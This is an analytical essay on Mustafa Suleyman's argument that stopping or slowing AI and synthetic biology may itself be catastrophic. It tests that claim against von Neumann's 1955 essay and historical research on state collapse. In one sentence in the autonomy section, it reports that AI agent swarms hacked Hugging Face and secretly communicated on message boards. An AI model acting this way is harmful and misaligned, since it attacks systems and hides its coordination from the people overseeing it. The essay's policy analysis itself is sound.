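# The containment dilemma: why stopping or slowing AI and biotechnology may itself be catastrophic

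## Suleyman's book and the dilemma it poses

The containment dilemma is the claim that humanity has no safe way of dealing with its most powerful new technologies, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. If they spread freely, someone will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe. If states control them tightly enough to prevent that, the result is oppression. If a society gives up new technology altogether, it declines. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, made this claim in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the author and publisher Michael Bhaskar. The point about decline matters because it answers anyone who is frightened by the first two dangers and asks why people don't simply stop.

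### The author and the book

Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in the summer of 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman later became a vice president at Google, working on AI products and policy. He then co-founded Inflection AI, and since 2024 he has run Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's own models. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he also leads the company's superintelligence team. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms humans.

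Suleyman warns that nobody may be able to contain these technologies, yet he is also helping to build them. He acknowledges this in the book and admits to bias about how much AI matters. Still, "we cannot stop" is a comfortable conclusion for someone in his position. His public statements have stayed close to the book. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he called on the leading AI companies to coordinate on safety, by which he meant telling responsible third parties how capable their models are. He was calling for oversight, which falls far short of a halt.

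Crown published the book in the United States in September 2023, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain the same year. The original subtitle was *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-first Century's Greatest Dilemma*. A 2025 paperback added an afterword and changed the subtitle to *AI, Power and Our Future*, though the dilemma remains central to the argument. The book's four parts cover how technologies spread in the past, AI and synthetic biology, what these might do to the nation-state, and ten steps toward keeping them under control. Suleyman titles the first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible, and they find many of its proposals for achieving containment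 naive.

### The two technologies

Suleyman and Bhaskar define artificial intelligence as "the science of teaching machines to learn humanlike capabilities". To build a modern AI system, programmers set up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, and feed it text, images or other data. An automatic procedure alters the values bit by bit to improve the output, so the system learns from the data instead of following rules written by programmers. Suleyman (2024) notes in *Containment for AI* that the leading models went from millions of parameters to trillions within a few years. The same method has produced systems that translate, hold conversations and write software, and that can work through long tasks as "agents" when people give them access to other programs. In 2023 Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance on a very wide range of tasks within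 three years. In September 2026 he told Herrera that models which had recently struggled to produce a coherent sentence could write flawless code and break into computer systems.

Synthetic biology is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. It relies on DNA working as a kind of text, a long chain of four chemical units (written A, C, G and T) whose order carries the instructions a cell uses to make its proteins. Biologists can now read that order (sequencing), change it in a living cell (editing), and build new strands from raw chemicals (synthesis). Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review of *The Coming Wave* for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, give examples of harmless uses. The company LanzaTech uses genetically modified bacteria to turn waste from steel mills into something useful. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate at the California Institute of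 Technology, developed enzymes that bind silicon to carbon, which matters for electronics. Biologists can also apply the same techniques to viruses.

Suleyman treats AI and biotechnology as one event because they work on intelligence and on life, and because progress in either speeds up the other. AI, for example, can search for useful molecules far faster than a chemist can. He may not support the biological half of his argument well. In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, Captain Brad Worley complains that the book lacks a detailed discussion of synthetic biology and, as a whole, overstates the threat.

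### Containment, and four reasons why it is hard

Together with neighbouring fields such as robotics and quantum computing, AI and synthetic biology make up what Suleyman calls the coming wave. A wave, in his usage, is the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in almost every part of life, as electricity has. He works from a count of twenty-four such technologies in history so far. They tend to follow the same course: they get cheaper and easier to use, and then they are everywhere. In the 1440s Johannes Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe, and fifty years later there were around a thousand. (Professional historians of technology, Mitcham and Fuchs remark, would find the wave metaphor simplistic.)

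Suleyman's book uses "containment" to mean "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". According to the passage from chapter 3 reprinted in Rowe (2025), *From the Page*, containment applies at any stage from the laboratory to the market, and sometimes means preventing a technology from spreading in the first place. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman says he mainly wants to keep AI "safe and controlled" without halting it, and would seal off completely only a few things, such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI malware. A ban is therefore one of many tools of containment, but he regards a world that has given up inventing as a failure.

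Suleyman's containment problem is that technologies spread widely and then produce effects that nobody could predict or control. Refrigerator manufacturers, for example, never meant to make a hole in the ozone layer, but the chemicals they used did so. In the printed glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar call this a "predisposition" of technology, while The Coming Wave's online *Glossary* uses the milder "tendency". The difference is minor, though a tendency sounds like something people might resist.

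All this would also apply to cars, but Suleyman thinks four features will make the coming wave harder to contain than earlier ones.

*Asymmetry* means that a small group can damage a much larger opponent. In the book's example, as SuperSummary retells it, an improvised force of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers attached small explosives to drones in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They destroyed vehicles and a supply base and made Russian troops retreat.

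*Hyper-evolution* is unusually fast improvement. Suleyman wrote in early 2024 that the computation used to train large AI models had grown a billionfold in a decade. Computing power that doubled every two years, the pace usually known as Moore's law, would have grown about 32-fold in that time.

Suleyman uses *omni-use* to describe technologies with so many applications that "dual use", the usual term for things with both civilian and military value, seems too narrow. In extracts from *The Coming Wave* copied by the reader esse (2025), he gives the example of drug discovery software, which could search a huge space of possible molecules for poisons as well as medicines.

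Finally, *autonomy* is the capacity to act without a person directing each step. This was largely a forecast when the book came out. Herrera reports that in 2026 swarms of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that agents secretly communicated with one another on message boards.

Fast improvement makes rules go out of date, and autonomy weakens the link between what a person intends and what a machine does. Asymmetry and omni-use matter more to Suleyman's argument. If a handful of people can do enormous harm with equipment that millions of others own for good reasons, the authorities cannot find the dangerous few by looking at who has the equipment, so they have to watch what everybody does with it. The drone story supports only part of this argument, because it shows a small force beating a larger one in a particular place, not bringing down a state.

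### Two poles and a closed exit

The first bad outcome is that openness leads to catastrophe. Suleyman's examples include automated wars, engineered pandemics and huge cyberattacks carried out with AI. He concedes that each may be unlikely but argues that the harm would be so great that even a slim chance calls for urgent action.

The second danger is oppression from control. Governments that take the first danger seriously will want to slow the spread of the technology, which will require surveillance on a scale that earlier tyrannies could not manage. Officials guarding against the worst case can build a dictatorship without wanting one, through a series of steps that each have a respectable reason.

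The third is decline caused by a standstill, which is a general and lasting halt to the development of new technology. Suleyman thinks states and companies are unlikely to agree to a standstill, and that it would be dangerous if they did. He writes that technologically stagnant societies are "historically unstable and prone to collapse" because they eventually lose the ability to solve their problems.

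Suleyman usually treats the first two outcomes, catastrophe and dystopia, as poles with the way forward between them, and gives standstill a different role. The glossary defines the narrow path as a possible "balance between openness and closure" that avoids both poles, and in chapter 1 he warns that the chance of keeping to it shrinks as the technology becomes cheaper and more powerful. Chapter 12 also describes humanity steering between "the poles of catastrophe and dystopia". He then asks whether humanity should "get off the train" altogether, and brings in standstill to explain why it should not, even though continuing could end in either catastrophe or dystopia.

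The book contains two versions of the dilemma. In chapter 1, the "core dilemma" is that a powerful generation of technology leads sooner or later to catastrophe or dystopia, both of which come from having the technology. The glossary defines the dilemma more broadly, as the growing likelihood that "both new technologies and even their absence" will lead to such outcomes, which makes going without the technology a third branch. Suleyman needs the broader version, because the obvious response to the first is to leave the technology unbuilt.

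It is also harder to defend. The glossary labels all the outcomes "catastrophic and/or dystopian", but they differ greatly. An engineered pandemic might, in the extreme case, be an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A society that stops inventing might become poorer and more quarrelsome over several generations and then change its mind. To rule out standstill as a way out of the dilemma, Suleyman has to show that it is so bad that a person who had looked honestly at the other two branches would still refuse it.

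### Cheap DNA synthesis, followed down each branch

Suleyman recalls a seminar on technological risk, held shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at which a professor talked about DNA synthesizers, machines that build strands of DNA to order. They cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, the price was falling fast, and one would fit on a bench in a garage. The professor said that anyone with graduate-level training in biology, or the patience to learn online, could use one. He ended by saying that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people.

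If the technology stays open, DNA synthesizers keep getting cheaper and nobody tracks them. Almost all the owners are students, hobbyists and small companies, but one of them makes a virus that spreads before its carriers feel ill and that existing treatments do not stop. The others at the seminar did not believe this. They thought such diseases must be hard to make, or that someone could surely lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman portrays them as refusing to face bad news, which is a little unfair. After making a strand of DNA, an attacker would still have to turn it into a working virus and start a pandemic with it. One would need to know how hard those steps are, and for whom, before accepting the figure of a billion deaths. Even if that figure is too high, the danger grows if the steps get easier each year and more people become able to take them.

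A government that chooses control over waiting to see what happens can begin by licensing the few companies that sell synthetic DNA by post, which restricts hardly anyone's liberty. But people who can make DNA with a machine in a garage don't need to buy it from those companies. To be confident that nobody is misusing such a machine, officials would want to know who owns one, what the owners buy and read, and eventually what they are doing at the bench. As the equipment becomes smaller and cheaper, officials would have to monitor more of people's private lives.

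On the third branch, governments ban the machines and the research behind them. The garage is safer if the ban holds, but laboratories lose a tool they use to develop vaccines, medicines and industrial enzymes like those Arnold designed. When a new disease arises in nature, doctors respond to it with whatever methods existed on the day of the ban. A ban on one kind of machine would still leave the rest of medicine free to advance. Only a halt across all technology would cause the general decline that Suleyman describes.

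Suleyman moves quickly between moratoriums and a lasting standstill. In chapter 1 he begins with "a series of moratoriums", which are halts to a stated kind of work for a set time or until a condition is met, and within a few sentences he is writing about the collapse of stagnant societies. In chapter 12 he asks about a moratorium on technology itself. Milder measures include pacing, which means deliberately slowing a line of development without halting it. These distinctions matter in practice. When AI executives were discussing a joint slowdown in September 2026, Herrera noted that it was unclear whether they meant a complete moratorium on certain work or only a slower pace. Assessing the dilemma therefore means asking both whether a lasting standstill would be as bad as Suleyman believes and how much of the harm would also follow from stopping one technology, or from stopping for a few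 years.

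## The argument against standstill, premise by premise

Suleyman deals with a general halt in a few sentences of chapter 1 and comes back to it in chapter 12, "The Dilemma". Set out in order, his case has four premises. Economists who study existential risk would add a fifth, and he could accept it without changing anything else:

1. Societies that stop innovating tend to collapse.
2. Living standards depend on continued innovation.
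3. People can meet some crises only with technology that nobody has yet invented.
4. Nobody could bring about a halt without intolerable coercion.
5. Dangers that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, persist during a halt.

The conclusion is that a standstill offers no way out of the dilemma.

### What each premise contributes

The third branch is frightening because of the claim about collapse; without it, a world that stopped inventing might merely be dull. Suleyman presents the claim as a lesson of history, so historians can check it, but he and Bhaskar write that stagnant societies "eventually" lose the capacity to solve problems, which could mean after thirty years or after six hundred. Even if stagnation and collapse tend to occur together, either could be the cause. For example, a kingdom that is losing a war and running out of money will probably stop paying its engineers, in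 which case its decline causes the stagnation.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that living standards depend on continued innovation. Modern civilization, they write, "writes checks only continual technological development can cash", a line that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, quotes in his review, *We can’t stop AI, but here’s how we might shape its effects* (2023). In chapter 12, they expect the world's population to start falling within the next century, which would leave fewer taxpayers and less expertise, with retired people drawing money out of the economy instead of investing it. They also expect demand for lithium, cobalt and graphite to rise by 500 per cent by 2030. Given these pressures, they think that "just standing still" would probably take a two-to-threefold improvement in productivity (output per hour of work) across the world.

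The less time allowed for that improvement, the faster productivity must grow. Over a century, productivity doubles if it grows by about 0.7 per cent a year and triples if it grows by about 1.1 per cent. Over thirty years, the same gains would require growth of 2.3 and 3.7 per cent a year.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also use "standstill" in two senses. When they say that standing still requires higher productivity, they mean keeping people roughly as well off as they are now. But when they say that "standstill in itself spells disaster", and expect decline at best and probably an implosion, they must mean a halt in technology, since a society that keeps its living standards hasn't declined. One can repair the argument by saying that without new technology, productivity won't rise enough to maintain living standards. This holds only if people can't get most of the productivity gain by spreading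 machines and methods that already exist, which is far from obvious for the poorer half of the world.

The premise about crises doesn't depend on decline. A rich and orderly society could still meet a disease that none of its medicines can treat. Suleyman writes in chapter 12 that without new technologies, the planet's great challenges "will simply not be met", and in chapter 1 he gives climate change, ageing populations and sustainable food as examples. Some of these challenges may depend more on new technology and others on wider use of what already exists, but one real case is enough to make the premise true. But for a crisis to make a halt catastrophic, it has to be very large, arrive during the halt, and require the kind of invention the halt forbids, with too little time to lift the ban and catch up.

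The premise about coercion combines the book's warning about surveillance with a point about incentives. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue in chapter 1 that these technologies have such commercial and strategic value that it is hard to see states or companies giving them up unilaterally. In chapter 12 they add that controlling technology ultimately means controlling "the people and societies behind it". If nobody will stop willingly, and making them stop takes mass surveillance, then a halt leads to the oppression that Suleyman fears on the second branch of his dilemma. If this premise holds, the argument hardly needs the claim that stagnant societies collapse, because the halt has already produced a dystopia. But the claim in chapter 1 is only about giving up the technologies unilaterally, and a government that would never disarm alone may sign a treaty under which its rivals disarm as well.

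The economists' premise concerns what they call state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. In a standstill, nuclear arsenals remain and nobody invents better protection against them. The kind of decline Suleyman describes might take generations, and people might reverse it, but a nuclear war would be quick and in the worst case would leave nobody alive to recover. The premise therefore adds existential catastrophe to the harms of stopping, which in Suleyman's account are mostly poverty and disorder.

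### Whether the conclusion follows

That depends on what "no way out" means. If it means only that stopping is dangerous too, the premises are more than enough to support it, and any one of the first four would almost be enough on its own. People who think a halt would make the world safe again would then be wrong.

Suleyman wants more than this, since he is telling people not to stop, and that requires comparing the harms of stopping and continuing. Suppose, with invented figures, that continuing had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, while a standstill had a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so and also brought two centuries of decline. All five premises could be true, and a reasonable person might still choose the standstill. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that the expected harm from stopping is at least as great as the expected harm from continuing.

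In chapter 12, Suleyman and Bhaskar come close to admitting this. They say some people might call standstill a third pole and the whole problem "a great trilemma", and they expect painful trade-offs between prosperity, surveillance and the threat of catastrophe. In a trade-off, people accept more of one bad thing to get less of another. It is then an open question how much prosperity to give up for how much safety, and giving up some is at least a possible answer.

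The premises about collapse and coercion are also hard to reconcile. A permanent halt needs an authority that can enforce it everywhere and indefinitely. That authority would govern a stagnant society, so by Suleyman's generalisation it should eventually fall, and people could then start inventing again. If it never falls, the generalisation has failed in the case that matters most. A permanent standstill is therefore harder to imagine than the argument suggests, though this isn't much comfort, since the fall might be bloody and much knowledge might be lost.

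### Breadth, duration and degree

"Stopping technology" can refer to measures that differ widely in breadth, duration and degree. A measure might cover all technology, one field such as AI, or a single application such as engineered pathogens. It might slow work down or halt it completely.

The moratorium on technology itself that Suleyman describes is at the far end of all three dimensions, but his own proposals are not. In chapter 14 he writes that it is possible to slow the wave "for some period of time and in some areas", a sentence that Mitcham and Fuchs quote in Issues in Science and Technology. He would slow the work rather than halt it, and only for a while and in certain places.

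Suleyman proposes using choke points, the places where a supply chain depends on a handful of producers. He and Bhaskar discuss the export controls that the United States imposed on 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to the advanced chips used in AI. They also note that six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet. They call the time gained this way "invaluable" and suggest using it to test an off switch, develop defensive technologies, pass laws and build alliances. Because he recommends these measures, Suleyman cannot believe that every attempt to hold back AI ends in ruin, and his objection is to a complete standstill.

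A society can stop one technological wave, or part of one, without stagnating. Readers easily lose sight of this. Giansiracusa, for example, summarising the book with approval, says that technological waves are almost impossible to stop and that nobody should want to stop them, because stagnation is not the answer.

### Two imagined worlds

Two invented cases show how much the distinctions matter.

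In the first scenario, every government agrees to freeze invention permanently. People may still use, repair and copy whatever already exists, and spread it to places that lack it, but nobody may develop new drugs, crops or software.

In the second world, governments impose a ten-year ban on any AI training run larger than the largest so far. A training run is the long computation in which developers adjust a model's parameters. Developers keep the models they have and can train smaller ones. Biologists, engineers and everyone else carry on as before.

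If stagnant societies collapse, the frozen world is at risk, because it is stagnant by definition and has unlimited time in which to collapse. The same argument doesn't apply to the world with the ten-year limit, which isn't stagnant. Suleyman holds that progress in AI speeds up progress in other fields, so a limit on AI would also slow progress in medicine and energy. That's a fair point, and it grows stronger as AI does more of the inventing. But it shows only that other research would be slower than it might have been, and collapse would require something much worse.

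Living standards follow a similar pattern. In the frozen world, the improvement in productivity that Suleyman and Bhaskar call for would have to come entirely from spreading old technology, and eventually there would be none left to spread. Under the ten-year limit, the world would lose whatever the forbidden models would have added during the decade. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.1 per cent a year, enough to triple it in a century, stopping growth completely for ten years would leave people about a tenth poorer at the end of the decade than they would have been. Halting one kind of computation would normally do less damage than that, unless the forbidden models were about to make growth much faster, as Suleyman expects. In that case most of the benefit would come late, and anyone who died of a treatable disease in the meantime would never receive it.

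The two worlds differ most in how they can respond to crises. Given endless time, the frozen world will almost certainly face an emergency that its old tools can't handle. The ten-year limit would be fatal only if such an emergency came within the decade and required a larger model than any in existence. If a new virus appeared in the sixth year, researchers could still design a vaccine with modern laboratories and the AI they already had. Governments could also write an exception into the rule, which isn't possible in the frozen world.

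To enforce the freeze, officials would have to watch every workshop, laboratory and computer on earth permanently, which is the surveillance state Suleyman describes and probably worse. Enforcing the ten-year limit would be more like inspecting factories, because the largest training runs need many specialised chips gathered in a few data centres, and the choke points he wants governments to use already exist.

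A narrow measure, such as a limit on the size of training runs, can need broader enforcement the longer it lasts. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that Inflection AI, Suleyman's company at the time, matched the language performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. If developers keep making efficiency gains like that, then by the end of the decade a permitted training run might produce a model that would have required a forbidden run at the start. Officials would have to lower the threshold and inspect smaller and smaller sites, or the limit would become less effective. The coercion premise therefore applies to the second world, which is a reason to keep such measures short or to plan for their end.

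The risk from existing dangers depends heavily on how long a restriction lasts. If the chance of nuclear catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the cumulative risk is about 1 per cent over ten years and about 63 per cent over a thousand. But the world would face most of the ten-year risk even without a limit on AI. The limit adds only the risk that the forbidden models would have removed, less any danger they would have created. The same correction applies to a thousand-year standstill, but it reduces the risk attributable to the standstill by a smaller proportion, because people might otherwise have invented some way to make the arsenals harmless in that time.

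If they are true, all five premises apply to a permanent freeze of everything. But the premise about collapse has almost no force against a ten-year halt to the largest training runs, and the other four then describe only losses that governments could estimate and might decide to accept.

### Von Neumann and the tangle of technologies

Suleyman could resist that result by arguing that narrow measures don't stay narrow. John von Neumann made a version of this argument nearly seventy years earlier in *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay that chapter 12 mentions. Von Neumann was a mathematician who helped found game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, and he built a computer that played a key part in the design of the hydrogen bomb. He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission in June 1955, when he told the readers of *Fortune* that the world was entering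 a crisis.

He begins by arguing that industry had made energy cheaper, communications faster and human activity easier to control, and that each of these increased the effect of the others. Because people's reactions and habits change little, most processes still took about as long as before, and the added speed extended them over larger areas instead. This caused no general disaster from the middle of the eighteenth century until the early twentieth, because industry could expand into new territory and states could merge into larger political units that absorbed the strain.

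By the 1950s, von Neumann thought, there was no more room. His clearest example was war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat, and only Russia could still do so. With nuclear weapons, he expected, any existing nation would soon be as fragile in war as an independent Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He attributed this to the size of the earth and the way people had divided it into states, not to anyone's mistake. He wrote that, for the explosive power he expected by 1980, the globe was "dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable".

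Von Neumann argued that governments cannot ban only the worst technologies, because technologies and the sciences beneath them are too entangled. In his view, holding back any one of them would "in the long run" require the "total elimination of all technological progress". This claim links the two imagined worlds. If it is right, governments could not choose how broad a ban to impose. People who began by limiting AI training would find that they also had to limit chip design, then the mathematics behind it, and so on until they had frozen everything.

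The qualification "in the long run" matters because von Neumann was explaining why bans would not resolve the crisis permanently. His argument does not rule out a ban with a smaller purpose, such as delaying one weapon until a government has a defence against it. Suleyman's own book also contains evidence against the strong form of the claim. Among the rare and partial successes of containment, Suleyman and Bhaskar list the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without abolishing refrigeration or the chemical industry. Suleyman and Bhaskar answer that such successes involve highly specific technologies, and that nobody has ever stopped a whole wave built on a general-purpose one. That is a good reason to expect difficulty in stopping AI altogether, but it has less force against a limit on training runs above a certain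 size, because those runs are a highly specific industrial activity.

"For progress there is no cure," von Neumann wrote. In the passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, the only safeguard he saw was to take opportunistic measures day to day or year to year, in a sequence of "small, correct decisions". He thought it useless to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and according to LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* he placed his hopes in "patience, flexibility, intelligence". A temporary limit on one activity that governments review as they learn more would fit that description quite well. So the essay supports Suleyman's case against permanent and general bans, but it gives about as much support to people who want to slow AI for a few years.

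### Vagueness and self-interest

Peter McCluskey complains in his *Book review* of *The Coming Wave* that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure looks like. At one point Suleyman describes a danger to nation-states and the present political order, and much later "an existential risk to the species". McCluskey finds the book's tone calmer than either phrase suggests. He can only guess what Suleyman means by containment, and he finds that Suleyman writes plenty about why it is hard in general but little about which rules would be easier to enforce than others.

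Suleyman partly answers this complaint. In chapter 1 he says technology fails when its overall effect is damaging, because it harms people's lives, fills societies with harm or makes them impossible to govern. The glossary also defines containment. But this idea of failure covers both a badly governed country and the end of humanity, and the argument against standstill depends on comparing outcomes. McCluskey's complaint still holds on that point, because "at best decline but probably an implosion" doesn't specify how many people would suffer, how badly, or for how long.

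McCluskey also points out that Suleyman moves too quickly from economic strain to collapse. Suleyman predicts that mass unemployment caused by AI would wreck tax receipts and put welfare programmes in doubt. McCluskey replies that many governments coped with a sudden loss of jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a year, and could tax the wealth that AI creates. Stagnation differs from a sudden recession, but in both cases the claim that a poorer society would collapse needs the same kind of support. McCluskey's remark about enforcement also bears on the coercion premise, because the amount of coercion needed may be quite different for a DNA synthesizer in a garage than for a data centre.

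A cruder objection is that Suleyman makes his living from AI, so he stands to gain a great deal of money if people accept that development must go on. A similar suspicion applied to von Neumann, who had advised the US armed forces since 1940.

Suleyman's Microsoft salary does not make his claim about stagnant societies false, and historians and economists with no stake in the company can test most of the premises. He has also said things that are unwelcome in his industry. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that, a few years after founding DeepMind, he warned a dozen leading technology founders and executives that AI could put large numbers of people out of work and that "the pitchforks are coming" for the makers of technology. They responded with blank stares. Giansiracusa credits him with going much further than most of the tech industry in discussing how financial incentives encourage dangerous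 risks.

Some of Suleyman's advice, though, suits someone in his position. He recommends export controls on chips bound for China, which hold back foreign competitors of American AI companies. He also says that credible critics of AI must build it themselves, which would bring more talent into the industry. McCluskey objects that this advice relies on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain. Mitcham and Fuchs raise a related doubt in Issues in Science and Technology. They wonder whether Suleyman himself has what he calls "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from frightening possibilities, since he hopes for worldwide rules that no existing institution seems able to enforce. His stake in the industry might well make him too hopeful about the one course that keeps it in business.

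Suleyman's interest matters most for the claim that companies won't agree to stop. When the head of a large AI laboratory predicts that laboratories will keep going, he is partly predicting his own behaviour and can help make the prediction come true. In an extract from the book published as *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), he says that technologists, more than anyone else, must face the problem, and that decisions made at the source can still affect how things turn out. If so, whether a halt is possible depends in part on what he and a few other executives are willing to agree to.

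## Do societies that stop innovating collapse?

Whether history supports Suleyman's claim about stagnant societies depends on what counts as a collapse. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), probably the most cited book on the subject, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity includes specialised jobs, social ranks, central government, law and organised trade. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter classes slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline, and he excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt to build an empire (quoted in Middleton, *Introducing Collapse*, 2017).

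By this definition, a country could grow steadily poorer for two hundred years without collapsing. Some of the decline Suleyman fears from a standstill is of this kind.

### How complexity uses up a society's reserves

Tainter sees societies as problem-solving organisations. When raiders threaten or fields dry out, people build forts and canals and appoint officials to run them. All this takes energy, which in the ancient world mostly meant food, fodder and human labour. Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) summarises his argument that each addition takes more resources per person, and that the return on further additions often begins to fall. People tend to solve the easy problems first, and they have to maintain each solution for as long as it lasts.

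Suppose the farmers of a kingdom produce 100 units of grain a year beyond what they eat. In its early years, the kingdom spends 10 on a garrison that stops most raids, and has 90 to spare. Over the next few centuries, it adds more garrisons, then roads to supply them, then tax collectors to pay for the roads. Each addition solves a smaller problem than the last, and eventually the kingdom is spending 90 units and has only 10 to spare. A failed harvest that cuts the surplus by 40 units would have left the early kingdom with 50 to spare, but it leaves the later one 30 short. The kingdom can't pay its soldiers, and distant provinces begin to doubt that they benefit from their taxes.

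A better plough that raised the surplus to 150 units would give the later kingdom 60 to spare, enough to survive the bad harvest. New energy sources do the same on a larger scale, as when societies that had lived on what plants captured from each year's sunlight industrialized and turned to coal and oil. But the extra margin lasts only until the kingdom spends that too. Tainter (1996), in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, concludes that problem-solving systems eventually either need growing "energy subsidies" or collapse.

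Suleyman's best historical argument comes from Tainter's theory. If new technology were banned, new problems would still arise, and governments would keep hiring people and writing rules to deal with them. Costs would keep rising, while the energy supply could grow only as far as existing methods allowed.

Still, the societies Tainter describes get into trouble by solving problems, not by giving up on invention. New technology also adds complexity, since an electricity grid needs engineers, regulators and police to prevent copper theft. Tainter (2006) found that some institutions survived by becoming simpler, so a society without new technology might also save itself by giving up arrangements whose burdens outweigh their benefits.

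Invention may also have diminishing returns. In *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky examined American patent records and doubted that innovation would stay as productive as it had been. But Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that followed patenting by American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending were rising. If that finding is right, continued innovation could postpone the problem for longer than Tainter expects.

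Tainter's theory is hard to test directly because nobody has records showing how much an additional official contributed to Maya or Roman society. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) represents his mechanism as a chain of energy stocks that run down over time, but calls the origins of collapse an "unresolved debate".

### How long states last

Luke Kemp, who studies global risk at Cambridge, compiled a list of dozens of ancient civilisations for BBC Future in 2019. He included only societies with agriculture, several cities, military dominance in their region and a continuous political structure. The civilisations on the list, from 3000 BC to AD 600, lasted about 340 years on average, according to P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*. The Kushite kingdom in north-east Africa lasted 1,150 years, while China's Qin dynasty was among the shortest-lived. In *The Mortality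 of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), Kemp calls his earlier list incomplete.

To find out whether societies wear out with age, researchers need the hazard rate, which here means the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The average lifespan doesn't show this. Samuel Arbesman looked at 42 empires from the same period as Kemp's list and found that an empire was as likely to end at 20 as at 200, which suggests that empires don't become weaker simply by lasting. At a constant risk of half a per cent a year, for example, the average lifespan would be 200 years, and an empire of any age would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the next century.

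Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with more data. They compared 324 states from MOROS, the larger dataset that Kemp built after his 2019 list, with 291 from Seshat, a databank of historical societies (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). Using survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how the risk of death changes with age, they found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Arbesman's sample of 42 empires may have been too small to detect such a rise.

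The risk of collapse would rise with age if societies became less inventive over time and suffered for it. It would also rise if they exhausted their soil or their ruling families became greedier. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions, which take wealth from most people for the benefit of a few, as possible causes. Kemp, Arbesman, and Scheffer and colleagues don't measure innovation. They all work from the dates when states began and ended, and a state's age doesn't show how inventive its people were.

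Kemp warns that an end date in MOROS can mark a complete breakdown, a change of constitution such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. In the later book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and adds that most states did not end in societal collapse. The familiar figure of about three centuries therefore mostly measures how long regimes last.

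Even in a better dataset, almost every state would be stagnant by modern standards. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey describes stagnation as the norm for most of human history. If so, technical change was slow in both the thousand-year kingdoms and the brief ones, and slow change can't explain why some outlasted others. The societies that innovate constantly are only about 250 years old, so nobody yet knows whether constant innovation makes a society last longer. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) notes that Scheffer and colleagues left out the most recent states, partly because they still exist.

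### Other reasons why states fall

Kemp blames inequality for collapse. He uses the name "Goliath" for a society built from hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy, and he argues that such societies undermine themselves. Rulers and rich families take more and more, which leaves the state vulnerable to shocks. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model where factions choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little discontent usually did no harm, but once enough political inequality had built up, the same discontent could suddenly bring down the state. On this view, invention may even help those who dominate others. Kemp points out that advances in gunpowder, steel and navigation provided the basis for the transatlantic slave trade.

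He also questions whether collapse is always a disaster. After the Old Kingdom of Egypt broke up, around 2181 BC, an inscription in a provincial governor's tomb described people so hungry that they ate their children. Archaeologists have found little evidence of mass starvation, but ordinary people's tombs became richer and more numerous. Much of the surviving writing comes from those who had the most to lose. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a set of Egyptian poems, includes the complaint that a man who once couldn't make himself a coffin now owns a tomb.

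Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. Ten years later, maternal mortality had fallen by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. On most measures Somalia had also improved relative to its neighbours, though schooling had got worse. The fallen government was an exceptionally brutal dictatorship, so one can't expect the same result elsewhere. Kemp expects future collapses to be much grimmer. Most people now live in cities, which collapse has usually hit harder than the countryside, and nuclear weapons are a danger that Egyptian peasants did not face.

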